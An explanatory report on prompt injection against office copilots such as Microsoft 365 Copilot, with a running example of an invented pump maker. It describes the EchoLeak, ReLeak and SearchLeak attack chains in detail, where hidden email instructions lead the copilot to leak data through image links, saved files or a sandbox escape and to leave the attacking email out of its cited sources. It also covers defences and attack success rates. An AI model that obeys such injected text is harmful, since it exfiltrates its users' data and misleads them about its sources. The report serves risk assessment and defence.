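# Prompt injection in vendor-supplied AI copilots: what the vendor handles and what the deploying organisation must do

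## Copilots, prompt injection and the assumption that the vendor handles it

An AI copilot is an assistant, built on a large language model, that reads an organisation's email, files and chats to answer questions or carry out tasks for its staff. Organisations buy copilots as finished products, much as they buy email or payroll software. The best documented is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that the product had more than 30 million paid seats.

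Prompt injection is the characteristic security problem of AI copilots. An attacker writes text that makes the language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or operator's, and with a copilot that text can arrive in an ordinary email. The vendor also builds the defences against this, so a buyer can easily assume that prompt injection is the vendor's responsibility. Whether that is right depends first on what the copilot does with a question.

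### From question to answer

Lindhaven Pumps, an invented company with 180 employees, makes industrial pumps in the Netherlands and has bought Microsoft 365 Copilot. Noor, who runs purchasing, asks Copilot which delivery dates the company agreed with its bearing supplier.

The language model was not trained on Lindhaven's correspondence, so the copilot has to find the relevant passages before the model can answer. Microsoft calls this step grounding. In Microsoft's account of the architecture, Copilot queries Microsoft Graph, the gateway to the data in Lindhaven's tenant (its separate area within Microsoft's cloud), for emails, chats and documents that bear on the question. It adds this material to Noor's prompt and sends the enlarged prompt to the model. According to Microsoft's transparency note for the product, the output then goes through more Graph queries, content classifiers, and checks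 for security, compliance and privacy before Noor sees it.

Besides the mailbox and the file store, Copilot can draw on web search and on files, images or links that the user attaches, as Microsoft explains to users. A customer can also add connectors, which bring in content from other systems.

Copilot retrieves only what Noor already has permission to open. This prevents a curious colleague from using the copilot to read the managing director's mail, but it does much less against prompt injection. Noor has permission to open every message in her inbox, including those from strangers, so a stranger's email passes the permission check. If Copilot follows instructions in that email, it does so with Noor's access to Lindhaven's contracts and price lists, which the stranger does not have.

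Newer versions can also take actions. Copilot Cowork, generally available since June 2026, is an agent, meaning that it carries out several steps by itself. In response to a plain-language request, it can send emails, schedule meetings, post in Teams and manage files. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork states that it stays within the user's existing permissions and that sensitive actions need the user's explicit approval.

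### Instructions inside data

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the copilot's user, for instance an employee trying to get round its safety rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the copilot will later read, and an innocent user triggers the attack by asking for a summary. Microsoft calls the direct form UPIA and the indirect form XPIA, for cross-prompt injection attack. The indirect form matters most to a company like Lindhaven, because anyone who knows Noor's address can attempt it.

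Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the one prompting the model. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant, code-completion tools and their own test applications built on OpenAI's GPT-4. In one case, instructions on a web page, invisible to the human reader, affected the model's behaviour when a user had the Bing sidebar open next to the page. They named the newly announced Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products that companies were releasing without adequate safeguards. They also described an email attack in which a personal assistant reads a message containing instructions, gathers private data and mails it out. They added that an email program that can both read and send messages could spread the injection from one user to the next like a computer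 worm.

Hiding the text takes little skill. An attacker can write it in white on a white background, and Microsoft (2025) points out that even a plain text file can carry an injection.

The attack works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Microsoft's standing instructions to the copilot, Noor's question and the supplier's email all enter that sequence. A developer can put markers around the email to label it as data, but the markers are also just tokens. They make it more likely, but not certain, that the model will disregard a command between them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model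 to approve it for interview, and the model treats the line as an instruction instead of data. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, conclude that software outside the model has to enforce which instructions carry authority.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", used it to mean the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he objects that many people now use it for jailbreaking, which is tricking a model into saying something its maker forbids. The difference matters to a buyer because a chatbot jailbroken into printing a recipe for napalm mainly embarrasses its vendor, while prompt injection can harm the customer whose files the copilot reads.

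### The three conditions for data theft

A successful prompt injection can lead to data theft if the system meets the three conditions that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. The attacker can then instruct the system to collect the data and send it to them.

Lindhaven's copilot meets the condition on private data because the company bought it to read contracts and correspondence. It takes in untrusted content whenever it retrieves an outside email, a supplier's PDF or a web page. Willison singles out email as a perfect source of such content, because an attacker can write to the assistant directly.

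Stolen data can leave even a copilot that only displays answers, and Microsoft describes several routes. The injected text can make the model include an image in its answer, with the data encoded in the image's web address on the attacker's server. To display the image, Noor's browser requests that address, which delivers the data without a click from anyone. A link works the same way, except that Noor has to click on it. If the copilot can use tools, the injection may be able to send the data through one of them, for example by email. Microsoft has closed some of these routes, including one that used images, and Cowork's approval step is an obstacle to another. Still, researchers have repeatedly found ways past the defences in Microsoft 365 Copilot, from the EchoLeak attack of 2025 to the three ReLeak attacks that *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026)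 reported in December. Other vendors' products are affected too, and Willison's list includes Slack, Google's NotebookLM and GitLab's Duo.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft, but an office copilot that could read neither private data nor anything from outside would be of little use to Noor. The vendor therefore works mostly on restricting the ways data can leave, while the customer can reduce the amount of private data within the copilot's reach by giving staff access to fewer files.

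The test covers only data theft. Greshake and colleagues also warned of injections that make a model summarise an email or document wrongly. For example, a forged message could lead the copilot to give Noor the attacker's bank account as the supplier's. No data would have left Lindhaven's systems, but the company would lose money when someone paid the invoice.

### Vendor, model provider and deployer

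Microsoft is the vendor of Lindhaven's copilot. It runs the product, writes the standing instructions, builds the filters and decides what kinds of links or images an answer may contain.

The model provider is the company that trains the copilot's language model. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, this is OpenAI by default. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own Azure cloud, although since June 2026 some requests can also go to servers that OpenAI operates (Berry, 2026). Anthropic's models power certain features, including Cowork, but Microsoft switches them off by default in the EU, so an administrator at Lindhaven would have to enable them. Microsoft also trains its own models and uses one in Excel, which makes it both vendor and model provider. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that 90 per cent of Copilot queries used an automatic mode that picks the model for each task.

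This matters for security because models may differ in how readily they follow injected instructions, and the model behind an answer can change without Noor deciding to change it. Contractually, OpenAI and Anthropic act here as Microsoft's subprocessors, meaning they handle customer data on its behalf. Microsoft says it requires such suppliers to meet its own security and privacy requirements. It also advises customers to check which subprocessors are active, since some are on by default.

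As the deployer, Lindhaven decides who gets the copilot, which files those people can open, which connectors and agents to add, and what staff may use the copilot for. A company of its size may well have made some of these decisions years ago, when it set up its shared folders without a copilot in mind.

### What the assumption contains

Organisations have good reason to believe that the vendor handles prompt injection. Customers of online software are used to vendors finding and repairing flaws on their own servers, often before the customer has heard of them, and copilot flaws have followed the same pattern. The security firm Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft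 Copilot by continually asking it questions* described another set of flaws, which the security firm Varonis had found and Microsoft had also patched on its servers. Willison is sceptical of vendors' assurances, but he grants that vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases on the longer list, usually by closing the route by which data left. The strongest warning in *The lethal trifecta*, that vendors will not save their users, is aimed mainly at people who combine tools themselves.

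Lindhaven could not have made those repairs because it has no access to Copilot's standing instructions or to the code that displays answers. In guidance that also sets out a table of responsibilities, Microsoft recommends that organisations begin with ready-made products "like the Copilot model" because this minimises the responsibility and expertise the customer has to supply. Taking that advice is sensible for a 180-person pump maker.

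The assumption that the vendor handles prompt injection combines three claims: that the vendor has defences, that they are sufficient, and that the vendor bears the loss if they fail. People can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the others.

Microsoft defends against prompt injection by trying to keep injected text from influencing the model, running classifiers to detect attacks, and blocking known ways of getting data out.

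Microsoft is likely to be more cautious than many of its customers about whether its defences are sufficient. It calls indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of current language models and writes that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". It aims to prevent an injection that gets through from doing harm, but this depends partly on the customer. The protections it describes include sensitivity labels, which mark files as confidential and which the customer can use to control what Copilot draws on, and the user's review of a draft before sending it. If nobody at Lindhaven has labelled anything, and Noor approves drafts without reading them, some of that protection is missing. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises organisations that design or adopt such systems to expect some attacks to succeed. David C goes further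 and tells those who own the risk that no product can fully remove it. Customers' experience with older flaws can mislead them about this. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form, has a repair that removes the cause. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, so a vendor can completely close one route out of a copilot without fixing the underlying weakness.

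Whether the vendor's defences are sufficient also depends on what is at stake. The same defences may be adequate for a copilot that reads canteen menus and marketing brochures but inadequate for one that reads merger documents, and the customer, not the vendor, decides which documents to connect.

Contract and law determine who bears the loss, regardless of how good the vendor's defences are. A vendor with excellent defences could still owe its customers nothing when they fail. If an injected email sends Lindhaven's price list to a competitor, Microsoft can close the route within days and protect every other customer, but the competitor still has the prices. Microsoft's terms apply even where the model is Anthropic's, so Lindhaven would have to check whether its contract with Microsoft entitles it to any compensation for a stolen price list.

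## How one email can make a copilot leak data

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider take private data from an organisation by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open the message, follow a link or approve anything, which made it a zero-click attack. Aim Labs disclosed it in June 2025, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

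Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), those earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious content or could take only a narrow range of data. EchoLeak had neither limit. Microsoft had safeguards along most of the attack's path, but Aim Labs got past each of them.

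### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Suppose an attacker sends Noor a long email from an ordinary outside address. The email first has to get past Microsoft's XPIA classifier, a filter meant to stop injected instructions before they reach the language model. Aim Labs' message passed because it looked like business correspondence, with instructions apparently meant for the recipient. Any filter would find such a message hard to catch, because suppliers ask Noor every day to complete a form or confirm an order, and blocking all such requests would make Copilot useless for purchasing. Ravia adds that developers have few realistic examples of injections to train a filter on, while attackers can vary topic, tone and language freely.

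The email then sits in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it. Retrieval systems commonly convert each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the user's question. In such a system, a short email about one subject would come up only when Noor asked about that subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email covering many subjects office staff ask about, expecting the system to split it into pieces that matched different questions. This was partly guesswork, since Microsoft does not publish how Copilot's search works. In Aim Labs' test, Copilot did retrieve the email in response to questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no figure for how often.

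So Noor might ask how many days of leave she can carry over into January, and Copilot would fetch the stranger's email along with the staff handbook. The safeguard at this point is the permission check, which the email passes because it is in Noor's mailbox.

The model now has the question, the handbook and the email in one sequence of tokens, and it follows the email's instruction to pick out sensitive information from the rest. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares it to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged one to open protected files.

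The attack could access everything in the model's context, including the chat so far, whatever Copilot had fetched from Microsoft Graph, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Ravia lists four safeguards that the attack bypassed, and none of them separated the outside email from this internal data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, recommends "provenance-based access control", in which access depends on where a piece of text came from. Such a rule could stop an outside email from directing how Copilot uses internal files.

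To get the data out, Aim Labs had Copilot write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot's filter was meant to remove links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in rarer notations that the page displayed in the same way, so the link stayed in the answer. The filter had the same gap for images, which load without a click.

Noor's browser would also have blocked an image from the attacker's server, because the server was not on the page's content security policy, a list of the websites from which the browser may load images. Most of the listed sites were Microsoft's own. Aim Labs searched them for a service that would fetch an outside address on request, and found one in SharePoint and another in Teams. The SharePoint service worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, while the Teams service required no action from the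 victim. Noor's browser would contact Teams, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's Teams server would then contact the attacker's server. The policy did not block this second request because it controls only the browser.

Copilot normally shows which sources it used, and an unfamiliar email among them might have made Noor suspicious. But Aim Labs found that the attacker could also use the email to instruct the model to leave it out of the references, because this safeguard depended on the model the attacker was already directing.

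### The three ReLeak chains

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but on 3 December 2026 the same team disclosed three more zero-click attacks (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). By then, Cato Networks had bought the team's parent company, and Aim Labs had become Cato AI Labs.

All three attacks begin as EchoLeak did. An outside email with hidden instructions sits unread until an ordinary question leads Copilot to retrieve it. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt injection blocked none of them. It also quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The three chains differ in how the data gets out.

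In the image chain (CVE-2026-124115), Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. When the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it from the attacker's server and so delivered the data to the attacker. EchoLeak worked in much the same way, but through Teams instead of Bing.

The file chain (CVE-2026-124132) did not need the browser. The injected instructions made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link that carried the data. Microsoft's servers process files in OneDrive and SharePoint in the background, and doing so sent the data out. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in the researchers' tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Noor could have read a normal answer and closed the window before anything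 leaked. A filter that checks only the answer on her screen, like the link filter in the EchoLeak case, would miss a link inside a saved file.

The sandbox chain (CVE-2026-78501) used Copilot's code interpreter, which writes and runs small Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, a virtual machine isolated from other systems. Microsoft states in its documentation that these machines "don't allow any inbound or outbound traffic" and that this prevents exfiltration. Cato's researchers broke the isolation and sent data from the sandbox directly to an outside server. Microsoft also scans the code for malicious patterns as it runs, but this did not stop the researchers. It deletes each machine when the session ends, but this cannot recover data that has already been sent out.

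For a buyer, the sandbox failure is in one respect the most troubling of the three, because it was harder to foresee. A content security policy deliberately allows some traffic, so a careful reader could foresee misuse of a permitted site. The sandbox was supposed to let nothing through, so anyone at Lindhaven who had relied on Microsoft's documentation could reasonably have left this route out of a risk assessment.

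Cato was not alone in escaping the sandbox. Four months earlier, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) described an escape that began when a user asked about a malicious document. The escape gave the attacker a live connection to the user's chat session, through which they could send prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next.

Antipov attributes the larger number of possible exits for data to Copilot's newer agent abilities. Lindhaven's exposure can therefore grow when Microsoft adds a feature, even if Lindhaven changes no settings. Finding such exits may also be getting easier. Cato's researchers directed AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers could presumably do the same.

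### SearchLeak, a one-click attack

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which Varonis described in June 2026, required the victim to click a link. The attacker could send the link by email, Teams, WhatsApp or any other channel. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, explains that the attack needed three flaws, one specific to AI and two ordinary web flaws.

The AI flaw was in Copilot's search page, which, like many search engines, accepts a query as part of its web address. Copilot treated that text as instructions, so whoever wrote the link could write Noor's prompt. The usual anti-phishing tools did not block the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft site. Once Noor clicked it, Copilot would start searching her mailbox.

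SearchLeak puts the attacker's text where the user's own question normally goes, but the user is not the attacker and may never have seen the text. It therefore does not fit neatly into either the direct or the indirect form of prompt injection. A filter that inspected only retrieved emails and documents would miss the attacker's text.

One of the web flaws was a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Copilot shows an answer piece by piece while the model is still producing it. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in the answer into harmless text, but it took effect only when the answer was complete. By then the browser had already processed the code for an image and requested it.

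The other web flaw was in Bing. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch a picture from any address someone gave it. The browser sent the request to Bing, Bing's server passed it on, and the attacker read the stolen data in the address. Taler points out that this class of flaw, server-side request forgery, is more than a decade old.

In its demonstration, Varonis extracted only the subject line of an email, but subject lines can contain one-time security codes, which may let an attacker into the victim's other accounts. Taler writes that the same method could reach message contents, meeting notes and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, including salary data and acquisition plans.

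Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory on SearchLeak, appeared on 4 June and described the flaw as fully mitigated. Cato reported its ReLeak findings to Microsoft between late July and late August, and the image chain again used Bing to pass data to an outside server. Antipov calls the two channels analogous. Microsoft's June changes evidently did not stop Bing from being used as an intermediary in a slightly different attack, and the newer attack no longer needed the click.

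Varonis also found a later attack chain, CoSnitch, that again used malicious links. CoSnitch also planted false entries in Copilot's persistent memory, TechRadar reported in August.

### Whether a customer setting would have helped

Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak. Other accounts differ. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* attributes the exposure to the default configuration, which suggests that a different one might have been safer. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* names two controls that Microsoft offered as possible mitigations. One uses data loss prevention tags, which trigger rules on how software may handle a message, to stop Copilot from processing outside email. The other blocks Copilot from accessing emails with certain sensitivity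 labels.

SOC Prime has the better case on the mechanism. If Copilot never processes outside email, the attacker's message cannot reach the model, and the rest of the attack cannot happen. It is less clear whether Lindhaven could have used this protection in time. SOC Prime describes the label control as a new item on Microsoft's product roadmap, so customers may not have had it while EchoLeak was unpatched. Even if they had, the label control would have limited what an attacker could steal without keeping the attacker's message out.

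Excluding outside email also makes Copilot less useful, as SOC Prime acknowledges. Much of the answer to Noor's question about delivery dates is in the supplier's emails. A company whose staff use Copilot mainly for internal documents would lose less.

The same exclusion should have stopped the three ReLeak chains, because each starts with an outside email, but neither Antipov nor Faisal reports testing it. It would not have stopped SearchLeak, where the instructions were in the link. For SearchLeak, Taler advises security teams to watch for suspicious Copilot search addresses, and staff to inspect long links and report odd behaviour. He also recommends reviewing the list of permitted image sites and cleaning up answers before the browser displays them, but in Copilot only Microsoft can do either.

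The table sets the five attacks side by side. Its last column is partly inference from how each attack worked.

| Attack | Entry point | Boundary that failed | User action needed | Customer setting that could have prevented or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outside email | Injection filter, link filter and the browser's list of permitted sites | An ordinary question to Copilot | Disputed; excluding outside email would probably have prevented it, if available in time |
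| ReLeak, image chain | Outside email | Injection filter; Bing passed data to an outside server | An ordinary question to Copilot | Excluding outside email would probably have prevented it |
| ReLeak, file chain | Outside email | Injection filter; background processing sent data out | An ordinary question to Copilot | Excluding outside email would probably have prevented it |
| ReLeak, sandbox chain | Outside email | Injection filter; network isolation of the sandbox | An ordinary question to Copilot | Excluding outside email would probably have prevented it |
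| SearchLeak | Link to a genuine Microsoft page | Separation of search text from instructions; late clean-up of the answer; Bing passed data on | One click | No preventive setting known; monitoring might have detected it |

Tighter file permissions would have reduced the possible loss in every row, but Noor's own contracts and price lists would still have been exposed because she needs access to them for her work.

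### Evidence of real attacks

There is no public evidence that criminals used any of these attacks against a customer. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. In its SearchLeak advisory, Microsoft answered "No" to whether the flaw had been exploited. Cato said on 3 December that it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak and no real attacks using it.

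Microsoft's assurance carries more weight than Cato's, because Microsoft runs the servers through which the stolen data would have passed and can look for traces across all its customers. Cato can report only what it has seen itself, and an attacker who had found the same route would have had no reason to tell anyone. EchoLeak was open for months after Aim Labs reported it, and Ravia considers it very likely that organisations using Copilot were at risk during that time.

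Both sides also have commercial interests. Microsoft sells Copilot, while Aim Labs, Cato and Varonis sell security products, and Ravia's article ends by recommending Aim Labs' products. The mechanisms are hardly in doubt, since Microsoft accepted the reports and fixed the flaws, but claims about how much danger customers were in deserve more caution.

Lindhaven would have found it difficult to settle the matter itself. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), an article on a website about forensic investigation, lists the records an investigator would need: the outside emails received in the period, Copilot's answers containing image addresses, the browser's outgoing requests, and the log of what Copilot searched. The investigator would then have to match a particular email to a user's question and an outgoing request. In the image attacks, however, the browser's request went to Microsoft and would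 have looked much like normal working traffic. In the file chain, the request came from Microsoft's servers and never crossed Lindhaven's network, so the company's firewall would have had nothing to record.

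## What vendor defences do and how often they fail

Lindhaven could hardly detect an attack like EchoLeak afterwards, so it matters a great deal how often Microsoft's defences stop one. Microsoft describes those defences in some detail but gives no failure rate for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Model providers, particularly Anthropic, publish failure rates, but usually for a model without an office copilot's filters and permissions.

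### Microsoft's layers

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The guarantee holds whatever the language model does, because ordinary software applies a fixed rule. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but acknowledges that detecting injections deterministically is still an open research problem.

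Software can mark an outside email as untrusted before the model reads it. Microsoft calls its technique Spotlighting and describes three versions. Delimiting puts a random marker before and after the email. Datamarking puts a special character between the words. Encoding rewrites the whole email in a scheme such as base64, which the model can decode but looks nothing like Noor's own question. In each version, the standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Marking makes the model less likely to obey an injected command but cannot guarantee that it won't.

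A classifier checks outside text for injections. Microsoft trains its Prompt Shields classifier on known attack techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. When the classifier flags a text, the application has to block it or take another defensive step. Microsoft writes in its security overview for Microsoft 365 Copilot that classifiers look for indirect injections at multiple layers of the product. An injection can still get through if it resembles nothing in the training data or reads like ordinary business mail, as the EchoLeak message did.

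Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how classifiers cope with such mail. They built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. In one email, the sender remarked that an automatic reply would be fine; in the other, the sender claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply. They then ran two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, on all the emails. They scored each version by the probability that it would rate a random email with the policy claim as more suspicious than a random email without it. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5.

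The test does not measure Microsoft's classifiers, and it is a little unfair to Prompt Guard, since classifiers like it learn to detect phrases such as "ignore all instructions". But an attacker can avoid those phrases, and a filter that reads only the email has no information about what Noor has authorised.

User approval applies to actions rather than text. When Copilot prepares an email, for instance, software holds it until Noor confirms. Microsoft requires approval for privileged actions and for actions that could alter content or send it out. The hold is a fixed rule, but it helps only if the action requires approval and Noor reads what she approves. In EchoLeak, the data left when a browser loaded an image, which required no approval.

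Microsoft also blocks some routes by which data can leak. Software checks Copilot's answer and uses fixed rules to block things like links to certain untrusted addresses. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to leak data through an image's address, Microsoft blocked it and looked for variants. Such a rule can be completely reliable, but only for the routes it covers, and the ReLeak researchers found three that were still open.

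Microsoft also hired an outside firm, Casaba Security, to examine nine Copilot implementations across Microsoft 365. Microsoft says it resolved the findings, and customers can download the assessment. A list of flaws found and repaired is useful, but Lindhaven can't use it to estimate how often future injected emails would succeed.

### What the published rates measure

An attack success rate is the share of injection attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends heavily on who writes the attacks, how many tries the attacker gets and how much of the product is running during the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports several tests that differ in all these respects. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the card for its successor, Fable 5.2, in November.

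The security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models, then kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across models. They cover 37 scenarios, such as stealing private data or making an unintended payment. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time. The 15-attempt success rate was 9.2 per cent against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 per cent against most others.

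In this test of models, Anthropic's ran with their general-purpose filters but without the safeguards specific to prompt injection. Other companies' models ran on their public services, with whatever safeguards those include. The comparison is therefore not exact, but if anything it favours Anthropic's competitors.

A benchmark can change over time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan test. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8 per cent for the same model after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the test. The filter settings had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase. A buyer who knew only the July figure would have underestimated the September rate by more than half.

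Anthropic also tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. In the table, "safeguards" means software that inspects incoming content for injections before the model acts on it. For the browser test, the term also covers a second check that blocks dangerous actions.

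| Test of Fable 5.1 | What ran | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shade, coding | Model | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, coding | Model | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Shade, operating a computer screen | Model | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
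| Attacks by professional testers, browser | Claude Cowork | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

Attack success rates vary too much between settings for a single number to describe the model. The same was true of an earlier model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt on a graphical screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt on a graphical screen, attackers had succeeded in 57.1 per cent of cases even with safeguards on. Tool use is probably the most relevant part of the Gray Swan benchmark for a copilot that reads email and calls tools, and Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 0.0 per cent on that part for Fable 5.1.

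A published score can also come mostly from a model other than the one named. Anthropic's filters for hacking-related requests send some of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95 per cent of the requests, and no attack succeeded on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published attack success rate of 9.26 per cent therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8. Lindhaven would have similar difficulty applying any model's score to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which often picks the model automatically.

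The browser test is the closest to what a buyer needs because it ran inside a finished product, Claude Cowork, which is Anthropic's office agent and is separate from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded when auto mode, Anthropic's name for its strongest set of safeguards, was on. Claude Cowork always inspects incoming content, but it can run without auto mode, and the zero result doesn't apply to customers who leave it off.

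Although no attacks succeeded in the test, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.27 per cent, or roughly three emails in a thousand. This estimate uses the rule of thumb that when n independent trials produce no successes, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. The testers had also developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and nobody rewrote them to get past auto mode.

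The safeguards around a model still matter. In earlier browser tests, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 per cent with improved safeguards. A vendor that buys a good model but surrounds it with weak filters would miss much of that reduction.

OpenAI reports that its recent models do so well on the commonly used tests that the scores are no longer very informative. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company therefore trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses before release. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. The indirect figure matters more for a copilot that reads strangers' emails, and it implies a failure rate of 2.87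 per cent. This rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's rates because the companies used different tests.

Google's newest models seem harder to attack than Gemini 3.7 Flash. PromptArmor describes *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in that result. If the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon was still vulnerable despite a perfect score on every other known test.

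### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks tends to make a defence look better than it is, because the developers can train against those attacks or similar ones. Anthropic warns that such lists can create a false sense of security, and cites *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr and colleagues (2025). They tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, they tuned their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. These were research defences, not whole products, and few criminals would put so much effort into attacking a pump maker. But the study shows that an attack success rate near zero is weak evidence of security unless someone has tried to beat that particular defence.

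Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar gap in a test assistant that could read and send email. The user had asked it only to read and summarise, so it should never have sent anything. Unoptimised attack emails made it send a message in 0.67 per cent of cases. When an AI model rewrote the emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, with up to 15 rounds in each of three separate runs, the success rate rose to 96.7 per cent. In 61.4 per cent of cases, the attacker's first email was enough.

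The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. The assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had explicitly identified an unoptimised email as a prompt injection. When the same claim of authority appeared in a forged quotation, the assistant treated it as the user's own instruction. The optimised emails also worked unchanged on other models, at rates from 63.3 per cent on GPT-5.4 to 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro.

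This experiment's result is a reason to doubt low scores from fixed tests, but it is not an estimate of Microsoft 365 Copilot's own failure rate. The attacker had the assistant's standing instructions, which an outsider attacking Copilot would have to guess or extract, and the assistant had no product filters or approval step around it. Newer models may also do better. Finished products can show the same gap, however. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an AI coding tool that scored 0.00 per cent in a commissioned test and 60 to 80 per cent, on a small sample, against an attack designed for it.

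Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than reality, because real attackers do not know how the target is set up and they risk being detected each time they try. This is a fair point about Lindhaven's own set-up, but a weaker one about the copilot, which Microsoft sells to everyone. An attacker could buy a licence, practise on their own mailbox for as long as they liked, and send Noor only an attack that had worked.

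### Many attempts at a small chance

A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try often. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. An attacker can make 100 attempts in one afternoon by writing to 100 of Lindhaven's 180 employees, and success in any one mailbox may be enough.

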